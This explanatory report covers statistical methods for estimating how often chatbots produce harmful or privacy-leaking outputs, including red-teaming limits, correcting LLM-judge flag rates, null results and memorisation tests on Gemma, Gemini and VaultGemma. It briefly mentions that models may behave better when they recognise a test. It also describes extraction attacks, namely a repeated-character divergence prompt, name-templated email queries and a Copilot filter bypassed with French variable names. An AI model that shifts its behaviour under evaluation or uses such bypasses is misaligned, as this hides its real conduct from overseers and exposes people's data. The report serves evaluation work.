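Finding an input that produces harmful content may also reveal little about real-world consequences. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears. They rarely test whether people could use the content, or whether they could have found the same help with an ordinary web search. This limitation matters most for dangerous instructions. It matters less for insults and privacy leaks, because an insult hurts the person who reads it and a private address has leaked as soon as a stranger sees it.

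A failed search shows only that the team did not find harm with the inputs it tried. Even those inputs may be unsafe, since an input with a 1 percent chance of producing harm on each attempt has about a 61 percent chance of producing none in 50 attempts. Most possible inputs also remain untried. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but no team could try every sensible one.

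A red team that finds no harmful outputs might have found some with more effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt will elicit it. A failed search is therefore better evidence of how hard harmful outputs are to find than of their absence. Readers can interpret it only if the team reports how long it searched, with what skills and tools, and under what instructions. For instance, finding no privacy leaks means little if the instructions never mentioned privacy.

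### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people more than they protect them. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, yet none led developers to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and external teams usually lack the power to block one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the practice has become too focused on flaws in the models themselves and is only a small part of the tools AI safety needs.

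Bullwinkel and colleagues reply that red-teaming is useful even though it can never guarantee safety. Their team finds failures, product teams fix them, and the cycle repeats until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 models. The aim, as in computer security, is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues are describing their own employer's work, and they support it with case studies rather than success rates before and after the fixes. But their critics concede that in all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

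None of the six exercises stopped a release, but that is weak evidence that red-teaming is theatre, since a developer who finds a problem and fixes it has no reason to cancel the launch. The charge is more convincing when a company cites red-teaming as proof of safety without disclosing what the testers looked for or what happened to the problems they found. A developer can answer it by running the inputs that produced harm, and reworded versions of them, on the repaired model and publishing how often they produced harm before and after the repair.

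## Combining the methods to estimate how often harm occurs

Manual review, classifiers and red-teaming find different harms, and each supports a different claim about a model.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | Harms that a reader can recognise | Most rare harms, and errors a reader can't check | About two minutes of a person's time per output | Roughly what share of outputs is harmful |
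| A classifier or LLM judge labels every output | Harms that fit its categories | Subtle harms, and harms outside its categories | Little per output, plus human labels to measure its errors | What share it flags and, after correction, what share is harmful |
| Red-teamers search for harmful outputs | Rare harms and unexpected weaknesses | Weaknesses that nobody thinks to try | Days to months of skilled work, or computing time | That the system can produce a certain harm |

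Testers can combine the three methods by red-teaming to learn which harms to look for, running a detector over a large sample of outputs, and having people check some of its verdicts. To estimate how often harm occurs, they need a sample from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 percent of GPT-5.4's replies broke the harassment rule on prompts that OpenAI chose because they had caused misbehaviour before. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations the figure was 0.063 percent, about 330 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on its hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

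### From flags to a prevalence

Take again the chatbot with 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It flags 1,089 outputs, or 1.089 percent. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards from this flag rate, which equals sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

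prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1 percent, the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the specificity the tester assumes. At 98.9 percent, the estimate is −0.01 percent, which is impossible. At 99.1 percent, it is 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct an LLM judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that had correctly labelled 91 of 94 negative cases, a specificity of 96.8 percent, and set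 the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate was below 3.2 percent. This avoids negative estimates, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there were no positive cases.

The formula also fails if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitored a company's transaction agent and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity, so only people who read unflagged outputs could have discovered the problem.

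### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

In a two-stage review, people read the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, they read all 1,089 flagged outputs and find 90 harmful. They then read 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged outputs. If none is harmful, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of the unflagged outputs are harmful, a bound derived in the next section. That is about 297 outputs, so the total number of harmful outputs is between 90 and about 387, or 0.09 to 0.39 percent of the log.

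This takes about 70 hours at two minutes per output. It doesn't require a specificity measured on another dataset, because readers judge the detector's flags directly. The result depends on the readers being right, though, and one verdict can change it substantially. If one of the 1,000 unflagged outputs is judged harmful, it represents about 99 harmful outputs in the log. The estimate then rises from 90 to 189, and the upper limit on harmful outputs among the unflagged ones rises from 297 to about 470.

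A tester can get more from the same reading time by sampling the suspicious outputs more heavily. Suppose the tester splits the unflagged outputs into the 5,000 with the highest detector scores and the other 93,911, and has people read 500 from each group. Each harmful output found in the first group counts as 10, because people read one in 10, and each found in the second counts as 188. These weights correct for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for harms too rare to appear in a plain random sample.

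Signals other than the detector's score can also guide the sampling. OpenAI had LLM judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. They are a good place to look for harms, but without the weights their harm rate would overstate the prevalence.

Checking only the flagged outputs measures precision but not how many harmful outputs the tool missed. Chu and colleagues had a model with no safety training write 2,500 texts on harmful topics and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Two people read a random 400 of these and, after discussion, judged them all harmful. This check suited their purpose of collecting harmful examples, but it could not be used to estimate how many of the 2,500 texts were harmful, because nobody checked a sample of the 1,143 that the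 tool had passed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels on a small random sample with a detector's verdicts on a much larger set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who added a refinement called PPI++ the next year. In the form given by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

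prevalence = H + λ × (F − f)

where H is the share of the sample that people label harmful, F is the detector's flag rate on the large set, and f is its flag rate on the sample. If the sample happens to contain fewer flagged outputs than the large set does, it probably contains fewer harmful ones too, so the formula raises the estimate. The number λ sets how far to trust this adjustment. The original method uses λ = 1, while PPI++ picks the value that gives the smallest margin of error.

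Suppose a detector flags 6 percent of 100,000 outputs. People label a random 1,000 and find 40 harmful. The detector flags 55 of the same 1,000, including 36 of the 40 harmful ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 + (6 − 5.5) = 4.5 percent. The best λ here is about 0.65, which gives 4.3 percent. The human labels alone would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, and PPI++ reduces it to 0.8. To get a margin of 0.8 without the detector, people would have to label about 2,300 outputs.

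A poor detector barely changes the human estimate, because λ shrinks towards zero. But the method doesn't help much with rare harms. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 is harmful and most flags are wrong, the best λ is about 0.08 and the margin shrinks by only about 4 percent. A two-stage review works better there because people spend their time on the flagged outputs, where most of the harmful ones are.

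### Error bars for LLM judges

Researchers often publish the share of outputs that a judge flagged as if the judge made no mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the Rogan–Gladen estimate with a confidence interval that covers both the sampling of outputs and the uncertainty about the judge. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, meaning outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. If n is the number of outputs the judge labels, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set, π is prevalence, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the estimate is approximately

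[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For the log of 100,000 outputs, with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful calibration outputs, this gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points on either side of the 0.1 percent estimate. Even after correction, then, the flag rate is of little use for estimating how often rare harms occur. About 99 percent of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points, which is still as large as the estimate, would require people to label roughly 100,000 harmless outputs, about as many as the entire log contains.

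The method is more practical for common harms. Lee and colleagues give an example with a flag rate of 30 percent, a specificity of 70 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, where about 200 calibration labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They also suggest starting with about 10 labels each for harmful and harmless outputs, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups to make the interval as narrow as possible.

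The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled its data 10,000 times, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculated the estimate. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. The paper resampled whole papers instead of single comments. A harm check should likewise resample whole conversations, because replies within one conversation tend to be alike.

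Researchers disagree about whether a tester can calibrate a judge once and reuse the result. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the share of harmful outputs differs between the calibration set and the test set, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. Their proof assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the output is truly harmful. Fiedler tested that assumption with judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. The judges' quality was measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, sharing the calibration between the models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

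The same thing can happen when estimating harm. Counts published by Wan and colleagues imply that OpenAI's moderation tool caught 7 of 22 harmful Llama 2 replies and wrongly flagged 11 of 498 harmless ones. Using those error rates to correct the tool's 7.7 percent flag rate on Llama 3 gives a prevalence of 18.5 percent, while the human annotator found 5.0 percent. The tool flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, so its specificity was lower on that model, and the correction treated the extra false alarms as detections of harm.

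Lee's assumption therefore seems unsafe for harm checks, where a detector's errors often depend on how a model refuses. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality on each model separately and publishing it with an interval. If the judge's quality is low, using another formula won't fix the estimate. Wan and colleagues add that researchers should publish the judge's prompt, version and threshold, and consider repeating a comparison with a second detector.

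### Estimates from real conversations

Three sources give harm rates for real chatbot conversations. *WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's records, including about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026.

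| Conversations | Detector | Harm | Chatbot replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT access, 2023–24 | Detoxify or OpenAI moderation | Toxic content | 6.58% |
| Publicly shared chats, 2023–25 | Detoxify | Toxic content | 1.6% |
| Publicly shared chats, 2023–25 | OpenAI moderation | Any flagged content | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 2026 | GPT-5 as LLM judge | Hate | 0.039% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 2026 | GPT-5 as LLM judge | Harassment | 0.063% |
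| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 2026 | GPT-5 as LLM judge | Sexual content | 0.110% |

These are all flag rates, with no correction for detector errors. The difference between the top and bottom of the table doesn't measure progress in safety, because the users, models, detectors and definitions of harm all changed.

The detectors in the first two sources often disagreed. In *WildChat*, Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent of users' messages and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both. Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a low threshold that makes false alarms more likely. Among the five chatbots, Claude had the highest rate according to Detoxify (6.4 percent) and Grok had the highest according to OpenAI's tool (6.3 percent), though the data included only 946 conversations with Claude. If either detector had a specificity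 of 97 percent, its false alarms alone would produce a flag rate of about 3 percent.

OpenAI's judges had passed earlier validation for its system cards, but the same problem arises at a smaller scale. If the hate judge's specificity were 99.96 percent, every hate flag could be a false alarm. The judge flagged about 270 replies, or 39 per 100,000. One person could read them in about nine hours, so OpenAI could publish the judge's precision with little effort. It would be harder to limit how much hate the judge could have missed. Even if people read 10,000 unflagged replies and found no hate, up to about 30 per 100,000 could still be hateful, which is almost as high as the rate the judge flagged.

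OpenAI also estimates prevalence before release. It takes conversations with an older model, has the new model regenerate the last reply, and uses an LLM judge to label the results. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534 percent of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected a lower rate in practice because of its other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. A revised simulation, completed before the team had seen that result, gave 36.5. Across all categories and three models, forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the measured rate.

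OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 and cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. This is about a seventh of the figure for GPT-5.4, but the two may not be comparable, because OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't check its previous forecast against the measured rates. When it compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same basis, it expected about as many violations overall from each.

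These sources give no comparable figure for privacy leaks. None of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked covers personal data. When OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent on hard prompts about personal data, 93.2 percent of replies were safe, but that rate has the same limits as any other result on hard prompts. The category "fabricated facts", at 322 per 100,000, includes only replies that present something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. A false accusation like the one against Holmen would count only if the reasoning indicated that it was false.

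### The privacy cost of looking for harm

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships, so searching real conversations for harm can itself invade their privacy. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings let it use their data to improve models. It left out temporary chats and those of business customers, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals.

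Each of these protections makes the estimate less complete. People who opt out may discuss more sensitive matters than those who don't. Removing personal details can also erase the evidence of a leak. If software replaces a stranger's phone number with a blank before the judge reads the reply, the judge can't tell that the chatbot revealed it. To avoid this, a developer could run its scanner for personal information before removing those details, inside the system that already stores the conversations, and keep only the counts.

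Automation reduces the number of conversations that people read, but it doesn't remove the privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that private medical facts can leak even from automated summaries designed to protect users. They tested a local copy of Anthropic's system with invented patients. Anthropic reported that in its own audit, outside testers couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

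Consent is a better safeguard, though it changes who takes part and perhaps what they write. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may behave more respectably when they know researchers are watching. Their dataset avoids that problem by using chats that people had already made public. However, people choose which chats to share, and someone who shares a link may not expect it to end up in a research dataset. The team removed personal details with Presidio and had an LLM check the result, but some details may remain, since Presidio missed many sensitive items in other tests.

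Outside evaluators can reuse public conversations to avoid exposing anyone new. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the resulting rates of bad behaviour were within about a factor of three of those in OpenAI's private data, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were much larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat rarely contains. An outsider can therefore get a rough estimate for ordinary chats without reading private logs, but only OpenAI can check its accuracy.

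## What zero detected harms shows about the outputs tested

Many harm checks end in a null result, meaning that the tester found no harmful outputs. A null result supports the conclusion that harm is rare only if the outputs were a random sample of the ones the conclusion is about, there were enough of them, the detector would have flagged a harmful one, and the criterion covered the harm in question.

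Testing more outputs can't correct for a non-random sample or a criterion that excludes the harm. Sample size and detector quality are easier to account for because a tester can measure both.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of a chatbot's outputs is harmful. One random output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n random outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

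(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean outputs the harm rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 percent. For samples smaller than about 30, the exact answer, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is noticeably lower than 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

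These limits are high compared with the rates that matter for a popular chatbot. OpenAI's judge flagged 0.039 percent of ChatGPT replies as hate. If a chatbot produced hateful replies at that rate, an error-free check of 1,000 random replies would find none about two times in three. A tester would need to check about 7,700 replies for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Small checks in research papers have the same weakness. If 20 teams each released a dataset in which 1 percent of the texts were harmful, and checked 100 random texts without error, about seven teams would find no harmful texts.

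### Allowing for missed harm

The rule of three assumes a perfect detector. A real detector misses some harmful outputs, so the probability that a random output is harmful and gets caught is p × sensitivity. This raises the upper limit on p from 3/n to 3/(n × sensitivity). A reader who catches half of all harmful outputs and finds none in 100 has shown only that the rate is below about 6 percent.

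| Clean outputs | Detector catches all harm | Catches half | Catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.15% |

The sensitivity in the formula is an estimate, usually based on planted examples. If a reader catches 10 of 20 planted outputs, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 27 percent. A cautious tester uses that lower figure, which raises the limit for 100 clean outputs from 6 to 11 percent.

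Sensitivity also varies by type of harm, so the same null result can support a different limit for each type. If a detector that catches 90 percent of slurs and 5 percent of private medical details flags nothing in 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.33 percent for slurs and 6 percent for medical details. For a harm outside the criterion, sensitivity is zero and the formula gives no limit. Planted examples won't reveal that problem, because testers won't plant examples of a harm they haven't thought of.

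A null result contains no false alarms, so a detector's tendency to raise them does not weaken it. If an oversensitive detector flags nothing, that is stronger evidence that the harms are absent than the same result from a detector that flags only clear cases.

### Outputs that come in groups

The n in the formula counts independent draws, which can include duplicates. If a chatbot sends the same greeting thousands of times a day, a random sample of its log will contain many greetings, and the limit will still be correct for the share of all outputs. The draws are not independent when the tester picks groups of outputs instead of single ones, for example by writing 50 prompts and collecting 20 replies to each, or by picking 50 conversations and reading every reply. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the second adds less information than the first.

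A standard correction for grouped outputs divides the number of outputs, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in each group and ρ measures how closely outputs in a group agree on whether they are harmful. ρ is 0 if outputs in the same group are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 if they always agree. With 50 prompts, 20 replies each and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,000 replies count as about 1,000/6.7, or 149, independent replies, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.3 to 2 percent. With a ρ of 1, they count as only 50, and the limit is 6 percent. A sample with no detected harms gives no information about ρ, since every output got the same label. Unless a tester has an estimate of ρ from similar data in which some outputs were harmful, counting prompts instead of replies is safest.

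A test can send many more queries than it has distinct prompts. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi sent VaultGemma, Google's privacy-protecting model, 200 queries such as "Email address of {name} is", filling in common first names. Two completions matched a real person's details that the team could confirm online. The team drew its queries at random from six templates and ten names, which allow only 60 different prompts. Because the model always picked the likeliest token, a repeated prompt would normally get the same answer. If the team had found no matches, the upper limit on the leak rate would therefore have been about 5 percent (3/60) instead of 1.5 percent (3/200).

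### Using what was known beforehand

The rule of three means that a harm rate above 3/n would rarely produce a clean sample of n outputs. It is often misread as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n. To get a probability for the rate itself, a tester needs the Bayesian approach, which means saying how likely each rate seemed before the test and then updating on the result. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, 100 clean outputs give a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 2.9 percent, close to the 3 percent from the rule of three.

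The probability a tester should give to a fix having failed depends on their other evidence as well as the test results. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's outputs used to be harmful, and the developer has installed a fix that either works completely or does nothing. If it does nothing, 100 random outputs will still all be clean 13 percent of the time (0.98^100). After seeing 100 clean outputs, a tester who initially gave the fix an even chance of working should put the probability that it failed at about 12 percent. A tester who knows that nine in ten similar fixes have failed should put it at 54 percent. With 300 clean outputs, the second tester's figure drops to 2 percent.

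Prior evidence is worth using, but it can determine the whole conclusion. A developer who is already confident in a model will stay confident after a test that detects no harms, even if the test was too small to detect any. Reports should therefore give the rule-of-three limit next to any Bayesian estimate, so that readers can tell how much of the estimate came from the test.

### Personal information in Gemma and Gemini outputs

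Google reported in 2025 that it had observed no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised from two groups of its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* covers a family of models that anyone can download, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* covers versions 2.0 and 2.5 of its main commercial models.

Google found the memorised outputs by prompting each model with 50 tokens from a training document and comparing its output with the next 50. An output counted as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance was at most 10 percent, which allows about five inserted, deleted or changed tokens. For Gemini, Google sampled more than 700,000 documents from across its training collections. For Gemma 3, it used "a large portion" of the training data and gave no number.

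Google then ran its Sensitive Data Protection scanner over the memorised outputs. The scanner uses broad rules to look for many types of personal data and ignores context. Google designed it to miss little, even if that meant many false alarms, and counted flags at any of its three severity levels. This makes it well suited to supporting a null result. But Google doesn't report what share of personal data the scanner detects, and other scanners have missed large shares of the most sensitive items in independent tests.

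Google scanned only memorised outputs, which makes sense for measuring how much of the training text that a model repeats is personal. A phone number in any other output might be invented, and counting it would confuse invention with memorisation. But if a model reproduces an email address perfectly and then continues with different words, the output as a whole doesn't match the training text, so the address isn't counted. The test therefore measures long-form copying and is weak at detecting short items such as contact details. It also doesn't cover invented numbers that belong to real people, or leaks from a user's files.

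The upper limit implied by zero detections also depends on the denominator. As a share of all 700,000 or so continuations, the limit for memorised personal data is 3/700,000, or about four in a million, if the scanner misses nothing, and about nine in a million if it misses half. As a share of memorised outputs, the limit depends on how many of those there were, and Google plots the rates on a chart without stating the count. If 0.1 percent of the continuations were memorised, there were 700, and up to 0.4 percent of them could contain personal data. If 0.01 percent were memorised, there were 70, and the limit is about 4 percent. Google describes the result as a low rate, "below our detection thresholds", which is more accurate than saying that the models leak no personal data.

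The scanner flagged nothing, which is weak evidence that there were few memorised outputs. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless passages, a modest rate for a tool that produces "many false positives". It would then flag none of 700 harmless passages only about once in 1,000 attempts, but none of 70 about half the time. The memorised passages may also have been mostly text such as software licences, which may contain little for the scanner to flag.

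For the earlier Gemma 2, Google reported no high-severity personal data, and lower-severity personal data in 0.00026 percent of memorised data, or about one case in 385,000. Google also reported that exact memorisation in Gemma 2 was below 0.1 percent, so finding 385,000 exact copies would have taken more than 385 million prompts. Counting approximate copies would reduce that number, but the percentage may still be a share of all the outputs tested rather than of memorised data.

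The change from 0.00026 percent to zero is not evidence of progress, whether the first figure is a share of memorised outputs or of all outputs. Suppose the rate in Gemini was the same as in Gemma 2. In the first case, a test of 700 memorised outputs would have had a more than 99 percent chance of finding nothing. In the second, a test of 700,000 outputs would still have had about a 16 percent chance of finding nothing. The better evidence that newer models leak less is that Google found much lower memorisation rates for long passages in Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 than in their predecessors.

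Google also tried an attack on Gemini that fills the prompt with one repeated character to make the model break off and write something unrelated. The team sent 3,750 such prompts, 30 for each of 125 characters. The Gemini 2.5 models broke off about 59 percent of the time, and roughly 0.2 percent of the resulting texts, or about four, matched training data. Google describes the matches as often boilerplate code or web content, but even if none of the four contained personal data, the upper limit on the share of such matches that do would be 53 percent.

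Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering "certain personal information" out of the training data and reports "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, but it gives no memorisation rate. Readers can't calculate a limit on the violation rate from "minimal". The safety policies it lists cover child abuse material, dangerous content, sexual content, hate speech and harassment, but not revealing personal information that could lead to harm, which was on the Gemma 3 list. A low violation rate under the Gemma 4 policies therefore wouldn't cover privacy leaks.

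### Copies that exact matching misses

Google counted near-copies as well as exact copies when it tested Gemma 3 for memorisation. It found roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorisation, so a search for exact copies alone would have missed almost all of it.

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stops a model from copying listed training text exactly. The list contains every ten-token sequence that appears at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Before the model writes each token, the filter checks whether it would complete a listed sequence and, if so, makes the model choose a different token. With the filter on, a search for those sequences will find nothing, whatever else the outputs contain.

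The models nevertheless continued to produce near-copies. They changed spelling, punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the original text. Many of the outputs closest to the original were lists of numbers, which raises concern about leaks of phone or account numbers. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. With its filter for public code switched on, it did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake until the prompt used French variable names.

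Without any filter, the team counted up to twice as many memorised passages when it accepted close matches as when it required exact ones. The team warns that its threshold for a close match, a score based on shared word sequences, probably misses some real matches and accepts some false ones. If those counts are right, an exact-match search in the worst case misses half of the memorised passages, so the upper limit on their rate after zero detections in n outputs should be 6/n instead of 3/n. The 10 percent allowance in Google's tests is better, but it wouldn't catch a paraphrase or a translation.

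A null result is uninformative if the test could not have come out any other way. If a developer blocks exact copies of training text and then searches the outputs for exact copies, the search will find none whether or not the model has memorised anything. The result therefore shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether it has.

### One home address in 100,000 replies

Perez and colleagues also asked the 2022 DeepMind chatbot 100,000 questions about home addresses. Their pattern matched an address in only one reply, and that address ("1234 main street") was apparently made up. They concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of generating valid home addresses.

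The sample was certainly large enough. With no real addresses in 100,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of 3 per 100,000. If the one match had been real, the limit would have been only about 4.7. The detector is the weaker part. Its pattern matches a number followed, after any amount of text, by the name of one of 20,000 cities. It would miss "14 Elm Road" with no city after it, an address with the house number written as a word, or one in a village that isn't on the list. If the detector caught only 10 percent of real addresses, the limit would be 30 per 100,000, which is still low.

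The pattern may have had a more basic fault. As published, it should also match ordinary phrases such as "20 years in London." One match in 100,000 replies to questions about where people live is surprisingly few for such a loose pattern, unless the team had discarded the false matches. Running the pattern on a few hundred invented addresses in different formats would have shown whether it worked. The team's pattern for email addresses did not need this test because it found thousands of them.

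The conclusion also depends on which questions the team used. The published phone-number questions are general, such as "What's your phone number?", and invite the chatbot to make up details about itself. If the address questions were similar, the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks where a particular person lives. In the email test, simply asking for a particular address sometimes produced a real one. If the pattern worked, "low risk" is a fair description of this chatbot's replies to the team's questions, but it doesn't extend to requests about named people.

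### When a null result is strong evidence

A null result deserves confidence when the sample was random and much larger than 3 divided by the harm rate that would matter, and when the same test has found the same kind of harm elsewhere. For example, a tester whose detector catches 80 percent of harm needs 37,500 outputs with no detections to show that fewer than one output in 10,000 is harmful. Reading that many would take 1,250 hours at two minutes each, so strong null results for rare harms will nearly always come from software whose sensitivity people have measured. An independent reason to expect little harm further strengthens a null result.

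Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) comes close to meeting all these conditions. Google used the same 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. The test can detect memorisation, since it did so in every Gemma model that Google had trained without the privacy method. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the memorisation rate at about three in a million.

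There was also good reason to expect a low rate before the test. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training sequence and adds random noise. This guarantees mathematically that including or leaving out any one sequence of 1,024 tokens can raise the probability of a given result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. For VaultGemma, ε = 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in one training sequence. A model trained without that sequence would produce the number in reply to a given prompt with a probability of one in ten billion. For VaultGemma, the guarantee caps that probability at less than nine in ten billion.

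The guarantee weakens quickly if the same text appears in several sequences, because Google counts each copy separately. With five copies, the factor of 7.4 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With 12 copies of the account number, the guarantee no longer rules out the model producing the number every time. Google's own sampling could include a document up to seven times, and popular text is also copied across many websites.

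Diwan and colleagues therefore tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, excluding those whose endings were repetitive or already contained in the prompt. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly (about 1,100) and came within the 10 percent allowance on nearly 13 percent. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9 percent exactly. The team couldn't check VaultGemma's training data, and a model can sometimes complete predictable text it wasn't trained on. But one completion was the second half of a long random-looking code, which no model could plausibly produce without having trained on it.

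Both results can be correct. If VaultGemma completes 7.6 percent of heavily repeated passages of this kind and at most three in a million passages overall, then the repeated passages make up no more than about 40 in a million of the training data. A uniform sample of a million would contain few or none of them. The total number of memorised passages could still be large. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so Google's null result is compatible with as many as 390,000 memorised passages. The null result is strong evidence that VaultGemma won't reproduce a passage picked at random, but the test on repeated passages is more relevant to someone whose details appear on dozens of websites.

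## Whether a clean test result carries over to use by the public

A clean test puts an upper limit on how common harm can be among outputs like the ones tested, but the public may get different outputs. People send far more questions than the tester did, including ones the tester didn't think of. They also use the model inside a product with its own instructions and filters, and the developer may change the product or the model at any time. Models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave better in tests. A test result carries over only if the mix of inputs, the number of tries, the product, the model version and the model's behaviour all stay close to those in the test.

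### The mix of inputs

Inputs come in different kinds, such as languages or topics. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all inputs and gets a harmful reply with probability hᵢ, the overall harm rate is a weighted sum:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

A small group of inputs can account for most of this sum. Suppose 98 percent of a chatbot's messages are in English, where 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful. The other 2 percent are in a language that the developer barely tested, where 1,000 in 100,000 are harmful. The overall rate is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000, or 24.9 per 100,000, and the neglected language accounts for 80 percent of the harmful replies. A test in English alone would put the rate at 5. If the neglected language grew to 4 percent of messages, the overall rate would rise to 44.8 even if the model stayed the same.

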